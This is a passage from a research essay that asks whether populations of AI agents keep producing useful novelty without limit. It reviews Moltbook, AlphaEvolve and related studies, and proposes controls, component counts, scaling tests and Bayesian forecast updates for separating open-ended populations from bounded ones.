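where L is research labour by people and AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If only labour doubles, progress speeds up by about 46%. If both double, progress doubles. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. This is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but an incentive is weaker evidence than a record of what Anthropic bought.

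Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. The doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but a shortage could still arise later, when agents have many more ideas to test.

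Measuring a whole company's progress also makes it hard to separate the effect of better models from that of agents' accumulated work. If agents improve the training of the next model, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, then part of that model's improvement comes from earlier agents. That would count as accumulation by the whole system of agents, people and computers. But the people and computers keep contributing too, and none of these measurements isolates how much agents gain from other agents.

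### Problems that people set

People supplied AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine with their goals and with the tests for what counted as an improvement. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its first discoveries, and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out goals that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Neither system is self-contained, because people add novelty each time they give it a new problem.

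Progress on a given problem can also end. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. There is a largest possible number, and once agents reach it, they can't improve the answer. Similarly, no version of the Darwin Gödel Machine can solve more than 100% of SWE-bench. The need for a test excludes other problems. Novikov and colleagues left out anything that requires experiments by hand, and Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that mathematics found by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to review it.

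A defender of these systems could reply that human scientists also work mostly on problems they have been given. Students get them from supervisors, and engineers get them from customers. A mathematician who proves an old conjecture has still discovered something new. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a given goal makes the solution less original. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a better way of multiplying matrices through 15 changes that no one had specified in advance.

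But human science as a whole also produces its own problems. Attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem, for example, led mathematicians to new theories with open questions of their own. A population of agents would do something comparable if solving one problem led its members to pose others worth solving. POET did this on a small scale, within the kinds of landscape its generator could create. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks evolve along with its agents, but in their experiments the tasks stayed fixed.

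## Tests that would separate open-ended from bounded agent populations

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents worked on tasks that people chose. Several recent forecasts assume that larger societies of agents will go beyond what people give them and keep growing more complex. None of the experiments described so far can test this, because each lacks at least one control that the earlier cases show is necessary.

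### What the forecasts claim

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, in what they call "a combinatorial society complexifying". They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

Evans and colleagues, whose essay also appeared in *Science*, argue mainly from history that every earlier jump in intelligence was social. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation keep what the last had learned, and writing let institutions hold more knowledge than any one member. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. This is a good argument that groups can know more than individuals, but it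 doesn't show that any large group will keep improving. Chimpanzees also live in groups, and their culture mostly varies without accumulating.

Some reasoning models stage debates between different perspectives while working on a problem, and strengthening these debates makes their answers more accurate. This shows that debate helps with a question someone has already asked, but it is little evidence of whether discoveries build on one another for years. An agent can also copy itself, divide a problem among the copies and combine their results. Copying adds labour quickly, though copies of one model may all have the same ideas.

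The same three authors had written earlier, in Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior*, that agents on Moltbook shared skill files much as bacteria swap genes, and that intelligence was "growing combinatorially". As with the TAP equation, such growth requires that the capacity to test combinations keep up with their number. They also admitted that Moltbook had turned from a lively society into a "spam-choked moonscape" in little more than a week.

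Antikythera, the research programme that Bratton directs, expects most socially significant communication to take place between agents. Its *Agentworld* adds that human and agent societies will both evolve faster, although Antikythera describes this work as "neither forecasting nor speculative fiction in the usual register". Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, compares Moltbook to a "wright brothers demo" and expects agents to start trading, hiring people and leaving messages that influence newcomers. *GlossoGen* (2026) studied agents that developed their own language and passed it on, even to weaker models, and concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution.

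*Agents in the Wild* (2026) claims that 27,269 Moltbook agents developed the institutions of human society in three to five days. The evidence is a count of topics, including about 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy. But agents can mention governance without governing anything, and their underlying models were trained on text about governments and markets.

Sceptics doubt that such agents produce much that is new. Alan Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", so that, given one idea, it would produce a cascade of others, like the reaction a neutron sets off in a nuclear pile. Kong and colleagues conclude that the closed conversations they tested were subcritical. They found no sign that conversations between more capable models narrowed less. Evans co-authored both that study and the forecast. The two are compatible because the forecast includes people, who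 were excluded from the conversations.

None of these forecasts gives a quantity and a date, so almost any outcome could fit them. A testable version might be that a population with frozen models and no new human input will keep adding useful tools for a year, at a constant rate for a given computing budget.

### What to count

One component is too few, since growth can stop at one level while continuing at another. A study could count at least four kinds.

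| Component | Example | When it counts as in use |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | A new technical term | Agents other than its inventor write it |
| Tool | A program that finds errors in data | Other agents run it and act on the result |
| Working practice | Testing programs before sharing them | Agents follow it in their logged work |
| Institution | A panel that settles disputes over tools | Its decisions still bind agents after its founders have gone |

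The phrase count is mainly a warning. If it keeps rising while the other three counts level off, the agents are probably rewording old ideas. The rules about use matter because a novel component may be useless. Of the attempts that Bhushan and colleagues scored, 92 were in the top fifth for novelty but the bottom fifth for results.

The list will miss any kind of component that nobody anticipated. In *TerraLingua*, the researchers developed their categories by reading early runs and then fixed them. This kept them from adjusting the categories to suit later results, but a new kind of behaviour might have no category. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), which treats economic institutions as something agents could design, has a better rule. When agents expose the need for a new distinction, researchers add it and report results under both the old and new classifications.

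Researchers who add a category partway through a study would also have to recount the whole log. Suppose a study finds five new kinds of tool a month, and in month seven an observer notices contracts between tools. If three new kinds of contract appear each month and the count starts in month seven, the rate of novelty seems to jump from five to eight. A recount might show that agents had been inventing three kinds of contract a month since the beginning, so the rate had been eight throughout.

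Outside observers should include both people and models that play no part in the population. They could judge whether pairs of artifacts are of the same kind, without knowing when agents made them or which experiment they came from. This keeps observers who expect progress from favouring the later artifacts.

### Reuse at random

Some artifacts will last by luck, so the study needs a neutral shadow like the one Bedau and colleagues built for Echo. Researchers can compute a shadow for artifacts from the log without running more agents. Each time a real agent reuses an artifact, the shadow records a reuse of one chosen at random from all those the agent could have opened at that moment. Artifacts enter and leave the shadow when they enter and leave the real population, and regularly resetting the shadow to match the real population, as Channon did, keeps the two comparable.

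If agents have 200 tools and reuse tools 1,000 times in a day, random choice gives each tool about five uses, and a tool will seldom be used more than 15 times. If a tool is used 60 times, agents are favouring it for some reason, though that reason might only be its popularity. A second shadow, in which the chance of picking a tool is proportional to its past use, can test for this. Tools that outlast their counterparts in both shadows are better candidates for adaptive novelty.

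Neither shadow would show whether the creed that told TerraLingua's agents to copy it everywhere was useful to them. To test an artifact's usefulness, researchers could save the population, remove the artifact from one copy and let both copies continue. If the agents without the artifact do worse at their work, it was useful. If they rewrite a missing tool within an hour, the tool was useful but contained little accumulated work. Repeating this with old and new artifacts would show whether agents still depend on earlier work.

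### The same models without contact

A population of agents may invent more than a single agent does simply because it uses more computing power. The natural control is to give the same models the same computing budget but stop them from reading one another's messages and artifacts. Whatever the connected population achieves beyond what the isolated agents achieve is due to contact between agents.

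That contribution is often small or negative. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team would make out of C. Processing information can't create more of it, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that sees all of C and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on M. The argument is sound for a debate about a fixed question. It doesn't apply when agents run different experiments, because then no single agent has all the results and each message can contain something its reader lacked.

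*PACE* (2026) compares many such experiments. In one, by Tran and Kiela, teams beat single agents by 7.7 percentage points when the thinking budget was only 100 tokens, which cut the single agent's reasoning short. The single agent led by 1.2 points with 500 tokens, and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. In another experiment, teams did better at finding financial information, which they could divide up, and worse at planning and software tasks that had to be done in order.

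How agents communicate also matters. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams and separate agents equal budgets on 11 optimisation tasks. Different models began with different solutions, but their proposals converged within one round once they had read one another's complete solutions. So a population could fail this comparison because its agents share too much too early. It could also fail because they have nowhere to store what they learn. Li and colleagues attribute Moltbook's lack of a stable social structure to the absence of shared memory. Pilot runs should try several arrangements, such as a searchable archive or sharing only test results, and the main study should use the best.

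Contact between agents clearly helped in *WybeCoder* (2026), where agents write programs and prove them correct. They split a proof into smaller goals and share their progress. Giving one connected system more computing power worked better than running two separate copies, up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, the advantage ended at about 22 calls.

One test is to compare what an existing population achieves with an extra month of computing against what a new population achieves in the same month, starting from nothing. If old artifacts still help, the existing population should achieve more. Once the new population does equally well, the existing one has stopped benefiting from its past. The point at which this happens could be a useful measure of accumulation.

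### Models, people and training data

Researchers should freeze the underlying model. *TerraLingua* argues that any growth in complexity must then come from the shared environment. A downloaded model is better for this, because companies can change the models they offer online. Researchers should also freeze the software that runs the agents, except for any parts the agents rewrite themselves.

Human input is hard to detect afterwards. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to infer it from the timing of posts. An agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, but the intervals become irregular when a person prompts it at odd moments. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Constant four-hour gaps give a score of 0, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and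 scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Irregular posters made up 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 37% overall, so their owners were probably paying closer attention. But we can't tell from timing who supplied the ideas. A closed study should therefore block human input, including the web, and an open one should log every incoming instruction and document.

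An invention may also come from the model's training data. In the naming game, pairs of agents earn rewards for choosing the same name, and whole populations can settle on one. Flint Ashery and colleagues presented this as the spontaneous emergence of social conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, found that the models recognised the structure of the game, and argued instead that the models were reproducing conventions from their training. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that contamination can spoil some experiments but deny that it rules out studying emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the line between emergence and retrieval thin.

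A search of the training data for matching words can miss inventions that appear there in different words. A study of *soft contamination* searched the training text of the open model Olmo 3 by meaning and found equivalents for 76% of the problems in one programming test and 100% in another. Researchers could apply the same search to a population's inventions if they used a model whose training data is public. They could also give fresh copies of the model the problem an invention solved, without showing them any of the population's artifacts. If one of 1,000 copies produces the same invention, the population wasn't necessary for it.

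This check matters most for institutions. According to *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, if a careful search for workable agent institutions kept finding familiar human types, this would suggest that those types are useful for more than human needs. If the agents are language models, a simpler explanation is that the types come from their training data.

Researchers should count components that are new to the population separately from components that the model couldn't readily have supplied, because an old idea can still be useful to a population that didn't have it. Only growth in the second count would show that the population was going beyond the model's training.

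### Raising the limits and registering a forecast

A population that hasn't slowed down gives no information about its ceiling, so the study should begin with populations small enough to stall. It should then increase the number of agents, the memory and the running time tenfold, one at a time. Increasing only the running time will show whether the stall was a pause. The study should also increase all three together, because Geb's complexity kept growing only when Channon raised two limits at once.

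Small increases in population size may show no effect. Kong and colleagues tried conversations with 1, 3, 5 and 10 agents and found no reliable gain in the range of meanings. A single large increase isn't enough either. Suppose a population of 100 agents stalls at 40 useful tools and one of 1,000 stalls at 50. The limit has risen, but each tenfold increase in agents might add ten tools or add 25%. These two rules predict 60 and 62.5 tools for 10,000 agents, which would be hard to tell apart, but their predictions diverge enormously at larger sizes.

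If cost rises in proportion to each of the three resources, testing all eight combinations of ordinary and tenfold settings would cost (1 + 10)³ = 1,331 times as much as one basic run. Each combination also needs repeated runs, because *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that small variations in one agent can change the course of a whole simulation. The combination that raises all three resources accounts for most of the cost, so researchers could run the other seven first and stop if no ceiling moves.

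Researchers should publish a forecast based on the early data before the later data exist. This would be a stricter version of the test that Wiser and colleagues applied to Lenski's bacteria. Kong and colleagues came close to this when they used the first 50 rounds of each conversation, or 5% of the run, to predict how far its meaning would eventually move from the start. Their average error was 0.060, compared with an average actual distance of 0.192. A bounded model can therefore give a rough prediction from early data, and a model that predicts continued growth should have to be more accurate.

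The earlier growth curves, fitted on day 50, show how scoring would work. For day 500, the levelling-off curve predicts 632 components, the curve that slows without a ceiling predicts 693, and the steady curve predicts 1,000. If the actual count is 690, the steady forecast has clearly failed. Chance moves such a count by about 26 either way, so 690 is about 14 times as likely under the slowing curve as under the levelling-off one. Real forecasters wouldn't know the curves' parameters so precisely, so they should give a range.

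### What each observation would support

| Observation | Novelty continues | Useful novelty accumulates | Rate rises | Bounded process that could also produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New phrases keep appearing | Weakly | No | No | Agents reword the same ideas |
| Blinded observers keep finding new kinds of tool | Yes | No | No | The model works through a large but finite stock from its training |
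| Artifacts last longer than in both shadows | No | Weakly | No | Agents obey texts that demand copying |
| Removing old artifacts makes agents do worse | No | Yes | No | Agents still rely on inventions from an early burst |
| The lead over agents without contact keeps growing | Weakly | Yes | No | Agents pool solutions to a fixed set of problems |
| More resources raise the ceiling on useful tools | Yes, over the range tested | Yes, if the tools pass the removal test | No | A larger population finds more of a fixed set of possibilities |
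| A registered forecast without a ceiling beats one with a ceiling | Yes | Only if it counts useful components | Only if it predicted acceleration | The ceiling is higher than the losing forecast assumed |
| Useful tools arrive faster on a fixed computing budget | Yes | Yes, if old tools stay in use | Yes | The population is on the early part of an S-curve |

No row can rule out a limit on novelty that the population would reach only much later. But several of these processes become less plausible when the observations occur together. For instance, a fixed stock of ideas from training can't easily explain tools that fresh copies of the model fail to produce and that agents do worse without.

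Only the last row supports acceleration, and only if the budget is fixed, because more computing power alone can speed up a population's output.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an agent population is open-ended, meaning it will keep adding useful components for the next ten years without levelling off. To update the odds on new evidence, the forecaster multiplies them by the probability of that evidence if the population is open-ended, divided by its probability if the population is bounded. The probabilities in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the kind of evidence matters.

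| Evidence | Probability if open-ended | Probability if bounded | New odds | New chance of being open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty is still rising after a month | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| The rate of useful novelty holds through tenfold scaling, with frozen models and no human input | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 to 9 | 74% |

A month of rising novelty hardly changes the forecast, because novelty would still be rising in many bounded populations too. If novelty had stopped within the month, the chance that the population is open-ended would have fallen to about 3%, so the early test can give stronger evidence against open-endedness than for it. Failing the scaling test would lower the chance from 10% to about 5%, because an open-ended population was assumed to have only a 50% chance of passing.

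The 74% result depends mostly on the 0.02 chance that a bounded population passes. A bounded population could pass if its ceiling were 1,000 times higher than anything the study reached. If that raised the chance to 0.25, the same evidence would raise the 10% prior to only 18%. The study should therefore start with populations that stall, and the controls are worth the effort because each one removes a way for a bounded population to pass.

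The forecaster also shouldn't multiply the two updates together. A population that passes the scaling test has almost certainly produced novelty for a month, so the earlier observation adds little. A steady rate of novelty isn't evidence of acceleration, even if the population passes the test convincingly.

### Should the test exclude people?

The best objection to this design is that real agents will work with people, read the web and receive better models every few months. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies by how permeable their boundaries are, and points out that in a fully permeable one, agents simply take part in the human economy. Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay involved. If so, we would learn little about real agents from studying a sealed population with a frozen model.

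There is good evidence that human input matters to novelty. Lai and colleagues describe a study of 87 stories that people and language models wrote together. The people's turns introduced more new meaning and shaped how the stories developed, while the models mostly elaborated on what people had written. A closed test, with no human input, would remove the source of most of the novelty.

But a closed test can still show what the growth of a mixed society depends on. Suppose each useful idea leads agents to r further useful ideas on average, and each of those leads to r more. If r is below 1, one idea from a person eventually produces

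1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

ideas, counting the original. If people supply ten ideas a day, the mixed society produces 20 a day when r is 0.5 and 100 a day when r is 0.9. In both cases the agents greatly increase what people achieve, yet they would stall if people left. At 1 or above, the agents would no longer need a continuing supply of human ideas. This is Turing's supercritical machine, and a long closed test is a way to look for it.

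The model is simplified, since r would probably fall as agents used up the easy ideas, but it shows why better AI models could matter so much. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the output from 100 ideas a day to 200, even though the agents would still stall on their own. Moltbook's conversations seem far from supercritical. Li found that the distinctive features of threads started by people faded by half in less than one level of replies, although this doesn't measure how many useful ideas a post inspires.

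The consequences of a failed closed test therefore depend on the forecast.

| Forecast | What failure in a closed test would mean |
|---|---|
| Agents left to themselves will build an ever more complex society | Strong evidence against it for that kind of agent |
| Agents will run AI research without people | Little, unless the agents could train their own successors |
| Mixed societies of people and agents will keep growing more complex | The growth would need continuing human ideas or better models |
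| Agents will make people more productive over the next few years | Almost nothing |

Automated AI research needs its own version of the test, because agents that are supposed to improve the model can't do so if it is frozen. Clark summarises speculation in a report on a July 2025 workshop that AI could multiply research productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. The participants disagreed about how fast this might happen, and Clark considers it an open question whether AI can take over every part of the work. A suitable test would still exclude human ideas but let the agents train new models on a fixed amount of hardware. Success would support the forecast even if the same agents had stalled with a frozen model.

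To test societies that mix humans and agents, researchers could run many copies of a population and randomly vary how many human ideas each receives. If doubling the human ideas doubled the useful output and withdrawing them stopped it, the agents would be amplifying human ideas. If output kept growing after the human ideas stopped, the population would be generating enough ideas of its own. Kong and colleagues' random interruptions don't settle this, because noise contains no useful ideas to build on.

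Such an experiment would also have to track how varied the people's ideas are. Lai and colleagues cite a brainstorming study in which 94% of the toy designs people produced with AI overlapped in concept, compared with none of those that people produced alone. If working with agents makes people's ideas more alike, people could produce fewer novel ideas just as the agents come to depend on those ideas.
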